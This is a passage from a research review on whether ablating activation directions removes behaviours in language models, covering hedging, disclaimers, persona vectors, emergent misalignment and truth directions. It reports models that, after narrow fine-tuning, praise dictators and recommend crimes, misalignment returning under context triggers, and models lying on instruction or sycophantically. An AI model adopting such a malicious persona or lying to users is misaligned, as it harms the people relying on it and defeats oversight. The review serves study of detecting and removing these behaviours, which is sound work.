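In the first row, expressed uncertainty correlates moderately with semantic entropy on TriviaQA and hardly at all on PopQA. Part of the mismatch on PopQA may come from the entropy measure, since on 31.0% of those questions the model declined to answer in every sampled response. The correlations were higher in the 70-billion-parameter version of the model, between 0.49 and 0.71.

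Adding the direction reduced confident errors, but mostly by making the model decline to answer. Averaged over the three datasets, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points, from 32.4% to 22.3%. Only 3.4 of those points came from the model hedging its wrong answers. The other 6.7 came from wrong answers it no longer gave, and it also gave 2.1 points fewer correct ones. Adding random vectors produced over two-fifths of the average reduction, and about three-quarters of the reduction on TriviaQA.

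Subtracting the direction made all three models express less uncertainty. Ji and colleagues call this "removing" the feature, but they subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction rather than projecting it out. They also note that the unsteered models rarely hedged while still giving an answer. Even a proper ablation in this set-up would therefore have tested mainly whether the models stop saying "I don't know".

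### Switching off twenty features

The strongest evidence on removing hedging comes from *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026), which tested Qwen3-4B on puzzles. In one example, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case and is not in the black one. When asked whether the stamp is in the yellow case, the model should say that it "might" be, or that it "is" if the puzzle also rules out the white case.

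The researchers used transcoders, networks that approximate a model's MLP layers with a large dictionary of features. They searched layers 20 to 29 for features that were more active when the answer was uncertain and that made "might" or "could" more likely as the next word and "is" or "did" less likely. They kept the top 20.

Amplifying these features by a factor of at least 2.5 made the model hedge on 32 of 34 puzzles where it had wrongly asserted an answer. When the prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer, amplifying them threefold corrected 30 of 82 overconfident answers. When the model rated its confidence numerically, the same amplification lowered only 1 of 241 wrong ratings of 5 out of 5, because the model already gave that rating an average probability of 0.95.

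The effect was also uneven on a different task, which asked whether someone could do probable things, such as starting a fire with kindling, or improbable ones. On the probable items, the intervention moved some answers from "somewhat certain" to "somewhat uncertain" but did not change the "very certain" answers, and amplifying the features further made no difference. On the improbable items, each increase produced more uncertain answers, and some became "very uncertain". How much the features change an answer therefore seems to depend on how plausible the model finds the event.

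Mazzaccara and colleagues also suppressed the 20 features on the 206 uncertain puzzles that the model had answered correctly. Scaling the features down to 75%, 50% and 25% of their activity lowered the share of correct answers to 69%, 39% and 16%. With the features switched off completely, the model asserted an answer every time. Switching off random features had no effect, nor did switching off the top 20 *certainty* features on puzzles with a definite answer. They conclude that the model asserts an answer by default, and that a small group of features overrides this when the evidence is incomplete.

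This experiment meets some of the conditions for clean removal. The model hedged before the intervention and stopped afterwards, and the random control had no effect. But the researchers selected the features using the model's correct answers and then switched them off on correct answers to the same puzzles, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to new prompts. They also supplied the beginning of the reply ("The stamp"), so the model had little left to choose except the next word or two, and they had selected the features for their influence on that choice. They did not check whether the model kept its other abilities.

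It is also unclear whether ablating a single direction could do as much as switching off all 20 features. Each feature writes along its own direction, so together they can span up to 20 dimensions. But they all push the output from "is" towards "might", and if that shared effect passes through one direction in a later layer, ablating that direction could be enough. If later layers use the features separately, it could not. Comparing the two ablations on the same puzzles would settle this, but the researchers did not do so.

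One of their measurements suggests that a partial deletion might be enough. The 15 strongest uncertainty features supplied about half of the direct push towards the hedging words, so switching off 20 probably left much of that push in place, yet every hedge disappeared. If the model asserts by default, a hedge needs a strong push to appear, and an ablation that only weakens the push could still remove hedging.

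### Disclaimers and requests for clarification

Many chat models also hedge about themselves with stock phrases such as "I'm just an AI". Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, computed a difference-in-means direction for such disclaimers in three models and subtracted it at one middle layer. On prompts that invite a model to talk about itself, the average share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 54% to 40%. Stronger steering lowered it to 5%, but 15% of those replies were incoherent.

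The random control also raises doubts about the result for Qwen2.5 7B, where subtracting the direction lowered the rate by 10 percentage points but adding a random vector of the same length lowered it by 25. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for this. The result for Llama 3.1 8B, a fall from 52% to 25%, is more convincing because random vectors had little effect on that model. Maczan did not project the direction out in any of the models.

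Readers might lose little if generic disclaimers were removed. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), warnings that AI-generated information could be inaccurate did not substantially reduce participants' trust in it. One participant felt more confident because the disclaimer made the system seem aware of its limits.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* reports that ablation made "derailed" completions rarer. In these completions, the model sought clarification instead of doing the task. Because the tasks were mildly unkind or inappropriate requests, these replies may have more in common with refusal than with doubt about facts.

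### What removing hedges would cost

A hedge about a particular fact is more useful than a generic disclaimer. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how useful such hedges are by asking five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version missing a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models to express uncertainty, so the hedges were spontaneous.

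The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for the rest. The wording of an answer was still a weak signal of whether it was right, with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. These figures count only explicit hedges, so some of the "unhedged" answers contain milder qualifiers such as "likely".

The percentages imply that the models attempted about 1,170 answers, of which about 520 were wrong and 200 were hedged. A reader who checked the 200 hedged answers would find about 128 errors. If an ablation had deleted the hedges and changed nothing else, a reader who checked 200 answers at random would find about 89. The hedges are therefore useful, although most of the errors were in unhedged answers.

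The models also asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the incomplete questions. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the complete versions. If an ablation removed declining along with hedging, as deleting Ji and colleagues' direction might, the models would probably guess on many of the questions where they now ask for clarification.

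Expressions of doubt can also affect accuracy, at least in reasoning models, which often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Hmm" to check their work. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) reduced these interruptions in Qwen3-1.7B by adding a direction at paragraph breaks, which is steering rather than ablation. On school mathematics, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points in this model and in larger ones.

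Many of the checks are unnecessary. In 1,000 reasoning traces, the model already had the right answer before 42.6% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, and in 97% of those cases the check did not change it. But other checks catch mistakes. Vitenko tried two selective versions of the method, and neither was better at keeping the useful checks.

Suppressing expressions of doubt did not always stop the model from checking its work. In one example, a ban on English expressions of doubt led the model to check its work in Chinese.

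## Can persona traits be removed?

A persona is the character a language model takes on in its replies, and a persona trait is one feature of that character, such as shyness, optimism or malice. Training gives chat models a default persona, the helpful assistant, but they can also play other characters when a user asks or a conversation leads them to.

Researchers have mostly strengthened the directions for ordinary traits rather than deleting them, so it is unclear whether ablation can remove a model's humour or empathy. There is much better evidence that it can remove the malicious persona that some models adopt after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Deleting a single direction from such a model has removed between half and nearly all of its misaligned answers, but a direction taken from one model does not always work on another.

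### Persona vectors

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a general method for finding trait directions, in which a model answers the same questions under two opposite instructions, one to show a trait and one not to. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) adopts this method and defines the persona vector at each layer as the difference between the mean activations on the two sets of replies. The activations are averaged over all the tokens of the reply because a persona affects the whole reply, whereas the refusal direction was computed from activations on requests.

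Two weaknesses are that the replies with the trait come from a model instructed to play a part, and that they differ in wording from the replies without it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) deals with the second by having the model read the same reply twice, with instructions that describe the speaker first as dangerously reckless and then as careful. Because the wording of the reply is the same, any difference in the activations must come from who the model takes the speaker to be.

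Chen, Arditi and colleagues steered models with persona vectors, including one for sycophancy. At inference, they subtracted a multiple of a trait's vector to weaken the trait or added one to strengthen it. They also tried what they call preventative steering, in which they added the vector of the trait they wanted to avoid during fine-tuning and stopped adding it once training was over. Finally, they tried a penalty that discouraged training from changing the component along the vector.

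None of these operations sets the component to zero. The penalty comes closest to a test of removal, but it failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions during training. Nadaf also lists two limits that Chen, Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. Steering against a trait at one layer does not always stop a model from acquiring it, and undesirable traits tend to rise and fall together. Deleting one trait's vector might therefore affect several traits.

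### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues applied a similar method to the default persona in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, ranging from lawyers to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each character over up to 1,200 replies. The Assistant Axis is each model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average over all the characters it fully played.

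The characters differed most along a direction that ran from roles such as reviewer and consultant to roles such as bard and ghost, with the default assistant near one end. But accounting for 70% of the variation between characters took between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model. Deleting one direction would therefore remove only one of several ways personas differ.

Lu and colleagues first steered the models away from the assistant. They told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Without steering, it answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Weakening the assistant persona left the models with some other persona, and ablating the axis could well do the same.

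They then tried the opposite, keeping the model close to the assistant by a method called activation capping. If v is the axis, scaled to unit length, and τ is a chosen minimum, then

h′ = h − v × min(v·h − τ, 0)

With τ = 2, a component of 3 stays at 3 and a component of 1 rises to 2, whereas ablation would set both to 0. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that ask the model to play a harmful character, without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks. To be useful, it had to act on several layers at once (8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama).

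The main experiments steer along the Assistant Axis and cap activations along it, but none removes the axis, so they don't show whether the assistant persona would remain without it.

### Ordinary traits

Allbert, Wiles and Grankovsky (2024), in *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*, came close to a removal test. They set out the formula for weight orthogonalization, but then adapted it to induce traits. For 179 traits, they computed a difference in means at layer 18 of Llama 3 8B and replaced the component along it:

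h′ = h − (r·h) r + α p r

Here p is the average component along r in replies with the trait, and α is a multiplier, which worked best between 1.3 and 1.4. In the running example, the component was 6.4 with the behaviour and 1.4 without it. With α = 1.35, every activation gets a component of 1.35 × 6.4 = 8.64, which is higher than the average in replies with the trait. The "shy" version of the model answered a question about business strategy with stammering and nervous laughter.

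With α = 1 and p set to the neutral value of 1.4, the same formula becomes the affine ablation that Marshall and colleagues proposed. Allbert and colleagues could therefore have tested removal by changing one number, but they would have needed a model that was already shy.

Zeng and colleagues provide a guide to which traits a model already has. They scored 53 traits from 0 to 100 in two models, first without steering and then while adding each trait's persona vector at increasing strengths. A trait is *natural* if its unsteered score is at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. It is *steerable* if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points, and *intractable* if it starts below 70 and barely changes, or if the model won't produce the examples needed to compute a vector.

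| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 5, plus "evil" |

The natural traits include empathy, patience and all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. The most steerable traits include hyperbole, hallucination and impoliteness. The table lists "evil" separately because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples. But a vector from a fine-tuned variant of the same model did produce evil replies in the original, so failing to extract a direction does not show that a model lacks one.

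Zeng and colleagues only added vectors, so the audit did not test removal. The natural traits would be the most useful to ablate, because the model already shows them. A trait that scores 95 can gain at most 5 points, however strongly the model depends on its direction, so the small effect of steering on these traits does not show that they resist removal. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not compare their vectors with random ones or systematically test negative multiples.

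### Adapting to the user

A model can also adapt its replies to the kind of person it seems to be talking to. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied this when users only hint at their race, gender or age, for example by mentioning a festival or using slang. They generated 50 pairs of conversations for each of nine groups. Both conversations in a pair covered the same topics and ended with a request for five film recommendations, but only one contained the hints. In Llama 3 8B, the hints significantly changed the recommendations for seven of the nine groups.

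The researchers averaged the differences between the activations at the end of the paired conversations, then projected the resulting direction out while the model wrote its list. This is a true ablation, and it targets something the models do without being told to. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it could suppress the influence of the hints and worked at least as well as an instruction to ignore demographics. Scores on general benchmarks stayed largely the same.

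The ablation was less reliable when a conversation contained two kinds of hint and the aim was to remove only one. Whether the other survived depended heavily on the model and the attribute. This may be because the activation differences for the two kinds overlap. Yan and colleagues found that they could largely reconstruct the difference for both kinds together from the difference for each kind alone. Ablating the direction of one difference also removes any part of the other that lies along it. If their cosine similarity were 0.5, the other would become about 13% shorter.

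Here the ablation removes the influence of information about the user, which is more like deleting a model's ability to recognise sentiment than deleting a trait of the model's own character.

### The persona behind emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code can lead it to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on bad medical or financial advice can have the same effect. Nadaf cites a replication attempt that found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models.

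Where it does happen, it suits a removal test well, because the misaligned answers appear in free generation, on questions unrelated to the training data, and the original model hardly ever gives them. In the studies below, another model scores each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

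In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-in-means direction at layer 24 of one misaligned model. Nadaf reports that deleting it at every layer reduced misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Deleting the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two other models, trained on different data with different set-ups. These effects are as large as ablation's effect on refusal.

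In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) obtained weaker results with Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Deleting the model's own misalignment direction in the most effective band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while deleting a random direction left them near 22%. Deleting a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code did not remove the misalignment.

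Nadaf tested a subspace instead of a single direction, and found it with the double-reading method before any fine-tuning. Projecting it out of a misaligned Qwen2.5-14B model during generation removed 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). The table compares deletions made in finished models, each using a direction or subspace intended for that model. The percentages of misaligned answers come from different questions and judges, so they can be compared only within a row.

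| Study | Source of what was deleted | Layers | Misaligned answers | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | The misaligned model | All | 17% → 0.25% | 99% |
| Soligo and colleagues | The misaligned model | One | 17% → 4% | 76% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | The misaligned model | All | 21.4% → 3.1% | 86% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | The misaligned model | A band | 21.4% → 9.8% | 54% |
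| Nadaf | The original model | Three | Not comparable | 36% |

Deleting the direction at every layer removed more of the trait in both studies that tried it, as one would expect if later layers can rebuild a deleted component. But in Drake and Eberstadt's model, it also made the answers less coherent. They calculate misalignment as a share of all answers, including incoherent ones, so some of the fall to 3.1% may come from answers that had become too incoherent to count as misaligned.

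Nadaf leaves open at least two explanations for the experiment's smaller effect. Fine-tuning may have used directions outside the original model's subspace, or deletion at three layers may have been too weak.

### Why a direction transfers in one study but not in another

The conflict between Soligo and colleagues' transfer result and Drake and Eberstadt's is smaller than it looks. How well one model's direction works on another should depend on the angle between their directions. If δ is the second model's difference in means and the cosine similarity between the two directions is c, deleting the first model's direction from δ leaves a vector of length

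√(1 − c²) × |δ|

The directions from Soligo and colleagues' misaligned models had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other at all but four layers. When two directions have a similarity of 0.8, ablating one leaves 60% of the other's length, and at 0.9 it leaves 44%. Since the ablation removed 78% and 90% of the misalignment, the misaligned answers presumably depend mostly on what the directions share, or appear only when the component along a model's own direction is strong.

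Drake and Eberstadt found much less overlap. The directions from code and from medical advice had a similarity of 0.27 after they rescaled the activations to vary equally in all directions. Rescaling also lowered the similarity between the directions from financial advice and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04. Ordinary ablation depends on the similarity without rescaling, but even at 0.57, ablating one direction would leave 82% of the other's length.

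The two studies also differ in their training data and methods. Soligo and colleagues made all their models from the same original model by low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Drake and Eberstadt's failed transfer was from a LoRA model trained on code to a fully fine-tuned one trained on medical advice.

LoRA may make misaligned models more alike, because it gives fine-tuning fewer ways to produce misalignment. Nadaf found that fine-tuning had shifted the activations in much the same direction in three LoRA models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. An index of how much the shifts had in common was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. But in the fully fine-tuned medical model, the misalignment seems to be spread across many dimensions of the weight change. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest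 parts of that change, misalignment rose gradually as they kept more. This might explain why deleting one direction in a band of layers removed only half of the misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt doubt that the training method explains the weak overlap, because the pair with the most overlap, code and medical advice, combined a LoRA model with a fully fine-tuned one. An experiment that varied the data and the training method separately would help settle this.

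### Deleting from activations or from the update

In another experiment, Soligo and colleagues removed the misalignment direction only from the adapter's update. According to Nadaf, this lowered misaligned answers from 17% to just 13%, although removing the same direction from the activations had almost eliminated them.

The simplest adapter, which has rank one, adds a fixed vector b to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Removing r from the update deletes the component of b along r. In Soligo and colleagues' model, the cosine similarity between b and r was 0.04, so this leaves 99.9% of the length of b and almost no change in the adapter's output. If anything, a fall of four points is more than one would expect.

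The adapter can still cause misalignment because later layers respond to b by writing along r. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and r = (0, 1). The adapter adds (1, 0), and a later layer of the original model reads the first coordinate and adds (0, 3).

| Deletion | What the adapter adds | What the later layer adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
| r from the adapter's update | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (1, 3) |
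| r from the activations | (1, 0) | (0, 3), then deleted | (1, 0) |

The adapter in this example has no component along r, so removing r from it does nothing. Deleting r from the activations works because it removes the component whichever layer produced it. The measurements fit this account, since the change caused by the adapter grew more similar to the misalignment direction in later layers, reaching a similarity of 0.42 by layer 40.

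This is consistent with the equivalence between ablation and weight orthogonalization, because editing only the adapter doesn't stop the original model's matrices from writing along r.

Nadaf found the same pattern with the persona subspace. Blocking weight changes along the subspace during fine-tuning left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the block. In finished models, only 0.3% of the weight change lay in the subspace, and subtracting that part did not reduce misalignment.

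Nadaf also edited the original model's output matrices so that they could not write along the subspace, then recomputed the subspace from the edited model. About 97% of the new subspace lay inside the old one. Complete orthogonalization would have made this overlap impossible, so the edit must have missed some components.

After the edit, adding the subspace back by hand began to raise a measure of misalignment at the same steering strength as before. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the edit had suppressed the persona without removing it. But the test shows only that later layers still respond to the subspace. They would do so even if the edited model never wrote along it, because orthogonalization changes what layers write, not what they read. The fact that the subspace re-formed is better evidence that this edit failed, but it doesn't show that a complete edit would fail too.

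### Deleting the direction during training

A researcher can also try to stop a persona from forming during training. The difference between steering and ablation matters even more here than at inference, because training adjusts the model's weights in response to the intervention. Suppose the original model has a component of 1 along the persona direction, and the training data would push it to 5. The table shows what an idealized training run would do if it could change only this component.

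| Operation during training | Component at the start | Change that training makes | Component once the operation stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +4 | 5 |
| Adding 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Subtracting 4 | −3 | +8 | 9 |
| Projecting out | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Preventative steering adds the persona vector during training. This supplies the shift needed to fit the data, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. Subtracting the vector makes the weights change to compensate. Projecting it out removes the incentive to change the component along the vector, because that component no longer reaches the rest of the model and so can't affect the loss. A real model might then learn the persona along other directions.

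Drake and Eberstadt observed the compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. When they steered the model away from the persona while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%, averaged over three training runs. Steering with random vectors of the same length did not raise misalignment. Researchers who relied on steering could therefore conclude that suppressing the direction makes a model worse.

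Projection had the opposite effect. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with LoRA, 4.75% of its answers were misaligned. This fell to 1.6% when they projected out the persona direction during training and switched the projection off afterwards, compared with 4.4% when they used a random direction. The model still learned most of the task, as 8.0% of its code was insecure, compared with 10.4% with the random direction. They ran each condition only once.

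Nadaf concludes that the operation explains the contrast, since Drake and Eberstadt also reduced misalignment from medical advice by projection. But they reduced it from 21.4% to 9.8% by deleting a direction in a finished 32-billion-parameter model. The steering experiment was done while training a much smaller model, so the two experiments also differ in timing and model size.

Nadaf's own experiment had the largest effect. Projecting out the persona subspace during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same dimension left them at 27.5%. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction for the assistant persona (average cosine similarity 0.565), but misalignment still fell to 0.0% when this overlap was removed first, which suggests that the projection did not work by changing the assistant.

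However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning the behaviour in its training data, which was giving reckless advice in one field. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, the model could learn to write insecure code without becoming a malicious character, but giving reckless advice may already be part of such a character. Nadaf also used the same alignment scores to measure the trained behaviour and the misalignment, so the two results are not independent.

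The projection may have removed either a malicious disposition or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Losing that ability would make the model worse at writing villains. Nadaf tested for this loss only with a related method, which stopped training from changing the weights along directions that misaligned models share. Under that method, a score for how readily the model portrays a capable wrongdoer on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 under a random constraint. Future ablations of persona traits should include a similar test.

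### Removing a persona by retraining

The alternative to deleting a direction is to train away the unwanted persona. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with a small corrective fine-tune of an already misaligned model. Nadaf points out that the result comes from one model and two sets of corrective data. Wang and colleagues think that corrective data unrelated to the original training mainly suppresses the misalignment rather than reversing it.

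A model can pass an ordinary test after retraining and still be able to adopt the persona. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment can return after common remedies when particular triggers appear in the context. Rao and colleagues (2026) alternately misaligned and realigned a model, and found that realignment did not reliably protect it from becoming misaligned again. Ablation may also fail to remove the behaviour if other directions can carry it, but researchers at least know exactly which direction they deleted.

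When the training data can still be changed, changing it may work better than projection. Drake and Eberstadt tested a method called inoculation, which presents the insecure code as part of a legitimate security exercise. It reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 0.0%, while projection reduced them to 1.6% in the same set-up. Casademunt and colleagues (2025), who had earlier reduced misalignment by projecting out directions during training, found that adding 100 harmless examples to the data worked as well. Nadaf notes that prompts can still bring out the unwanted behaviour in inoculated models, so inoculation doesn't erase the persona either.

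## Can truthfulness or lying be removed?

A language model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia may not have learned the answer, or it may have learned it and be following an instruction to lie. A model *represents* truth if its activations distinguish true statements from false ones. It is *truthful* if it tends to say true things, and it *lies on instruction* if it gives a wrong answer when it could have given the right one. Ablating a direction that represents truth need not affect truthfulness or lying. Representing truth may even help a model lie, since it can reliably avoid the right answer only if it has learned that the capital is Canberra.

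Ablating one direction can stop a model from confirming true statements in a yes-or-no test. But a model that had started answering "No" to everything would produce the same result, and there is little evidence about the effect on free text. The evidence that instructed lying can be removed is more convincing, but it comes from switching off a dozen attention heads, which removes much more than a single direction.

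### Turning true answers into false ones

Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, define a truth direction by the effects of intervening on it. They give a model a statement such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and instruct it to answer "Yes" if the statement is accurate and "No" if it isn't. Projecting out a truth direction should turn a correct "Yes" into "No". Adding the direction when the statement is false should turn "No" into "Yes", and adding larger multiples should do so more often.

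The second condition shows that this direction represents statements as true, rather than making the model truthful. When adding the direction to a model's activations makes it say "Yes" to a false statement, the model has become less truthful.

To find such directions, the researchers used an optimization procedure that rewarded both effects and penalized changes to the model's replies to unrelated instructions. The statements concerned cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals. They ablated the directions at every layer and token, as in the refusal study. They then measured the answer switching rate, the share of correctly answered prompts where the answer becomes false. With a single direction, the rate was 98.6% in Qwen2.5 3B and 100% in the other four models.

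Taken at face value, this ablation removed the behaviour more completely than Arditi and colleagues removed refusal. It also had little effect on 200 unrelated prompts, where the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's output probabilities change, was between 0.026 and 0.045. But the optimization had minimized this quantity, and Yu and colleagues had chosen prompts unlikely to raise factual disputes. The low values therefore don't show whether the models could still answer factual questions in their own words. They also report no comparison with random directions.

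They also looked for *cones*, sets of directions that all have the same effect. A cone contains every weighted sum of several perpendicular directions in which no weight is negative. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular, their cone includes v₁, v₂ and (v₁ + v₂)/√2, but not v₁ − v₂. The researchers sampled 64 directions from each cone and tested them one at a time. The table shows the average switching rate in percent.

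| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Extra dimensions never worked better than a single direction, and in the two smallest models they made the average result much worse. But in the larger models, ablating almost any direction in a five-dimensional cone flipped the answer.

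Deleting either of two perpendicular directions can have the full effect if the behaviour depends on both. Suppose a model answers "Yes" only if two components add up to more than 6, and each component is 5 for a true statement. Deleting either one leaves a sum of 5, so the answer becomes "No". In the earlier example, either component was enough to produce the behaviour, so deleting one had no effect. So even if ablating one direction removes a behaviour completely, other directions may do the same.

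Yu and colleagues also report that every direction in each cone except the first is almost exactly perpendicular to the difference in means, and conclude that the difference in means captures only one facet of truth. But the reported cosine similarities are around 10⁻⁹, whereas two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02 in absolute value. The search procedure presumably forced these directions to be perpendicular, in which case the similarities are not evidence of how the model represents truth.

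### What a flipped answer shows

Yu and colleagues ablated the direction on true statements and added it on false ones. A model that answered "No" to everything after the ablation would therefore have a switching rate of 100%, although it would still be right about every false statement.

| Behaviour after ablation | Answer to a true statement | Answer to a false statement | Switching rate on true statements | Accuracy if half are true |
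|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Yes | No | 0% | 100% |
| Always "No" | No | No | 100% | 50% |
| Always wrong | No | Yes | 100% | 0% |

The second model can no longer judge statements, whereas the third still distinguishes true from false perfectly but reports the opposite. Testing the ablation on false statements would reveal the difference.

An ablation can also lower accuracy without removing truthfulness, by stopping the model from producing the answer word. Ignoring the final normalization, a model's score for a possible next word is the dot product of the activation with the word's output vector. Ablating that vector's direction at the last layer makes the score zero, whether or not the word is the right answer. In a check on Minerva-7B, ablating the direction of an answer word reduced the number of correct answers from 116 to 17, while ablating a random direction left it at 113.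 A large drop in accuracy that a random direction doesn't reproduce is therefore not enough to show that an ablation removed truthfulness.

Some evidence suggests that Yu and colleagues' directions are not tied to particular words. Their results were similar when the permitted answers were "true" and "false", and when they let the models use any word, the models sometimes answered in other languages, such as "Nein". But the models were still judging statements that the researchers supplied. The researchers did not test whether the models made more false claims when writing freely.

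Truthfulness in conversation may also depend on directions that have little to do with judging whether statements are true. For example, ablating the refusal direction lowered TruthfulQA scores in all 13 models that Arditi and colleagues tested, perhaps because it made the models less likely to correct a false premise.

### General and specific truth directions

Yu and colleagues' statements covered three narrow topics, and a direction that works for city names may not work for logic or ethics. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five types of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one type generalized well to the others. But they were close to chance (AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to match the user's.

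A probe trained on all the data did well on all of it, including sycophantic lying. So there are general truth directions, even though training a probe on only one type of truth does not find them.

The researchers then looked for directions specific to one type. They applied iterative nullspace projection to all types together, then to smaller groups of types, and finally trained probes on each type separately. For empirical facts, they had removed 14 shared directions by then. The single-type probes still identified true statements of their own type with high accuracy, but were near chance on the others. Deleting a general truth direction would therefore leave a lot of information about truth in the activations.

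Chat training seems to separate sycophantic lying further from ordinary falsehood. Probes trained on the four types other than ethical truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. The discussion of sycophantic agreement left open whether its direction simply represents falsehood, but in chat models the two seem to be largely distinct.

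To test whether the directions influence answers, Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding a fixed multiple of each direction at one layer. They measured the gap in log-probability between the right answer to a factual question and a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one type of truth increased the gap by 0.05 on average. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, and the direction specific to sycophancy reduced it more.

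These effects are small. A gain of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by e^0.05, or about 1.05, which would raise odds of 3 to 1 to about 3.15 to 1. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that steering changed the model's confidence but did not reliably change its answers. They did not test whether removing any of these directions changes the model's answers.

They attribute the harm to the general direction mixing factual truth with sycophancy, while the test questions concerned only facts. Suppose that steering along a factual direction widens the gap by 0.05 and steering along a perpendicular sycophancy direction narrows it by 0.15. If the effects add, steering the same distance along an equal mixture of the two changes the gap by (0.05 − 0.15)/√2, or about −0.07. A probe could still use the mixture to detect both kinds of falsehood, so a direction can be useful for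 reading truth from activations even if the model never uses it as a single variable.

### Why a readable direction may not drive answers

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly, and took a truth direction from its activations at layer 20. The direction separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, but projecting it out at that layer changed only 18.1% of the answers.

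The researchers deleted the component at only one layer, so later layers could have rebuilt it. But they also found that the features most important to the probe are mostly not the ones that most affect the model's output. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features and ranked these in two ways. One ranking used the dot product of each feature's direction with the probe's direction. The other used the gradient of the model's output, which estimates how much a small change in the feature would shift the output towards "True" or "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

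The researchers then deleted groups of features at layer 20 and counted how many answers changed.

| What was deleted | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features ranked highly by both the probe and the gradient | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.8% |
| 16 random features | 0.7% |

With 54 features from both lists, the share rose to 27%, compared with about 6% for features ranked highly only by the probe and 1% for random features. The amount deleted does not explain the difference, because the 16 features from both lists made up only 5.7% of the activation's length, while the 16 most aligned with the probe made up 13.9%.

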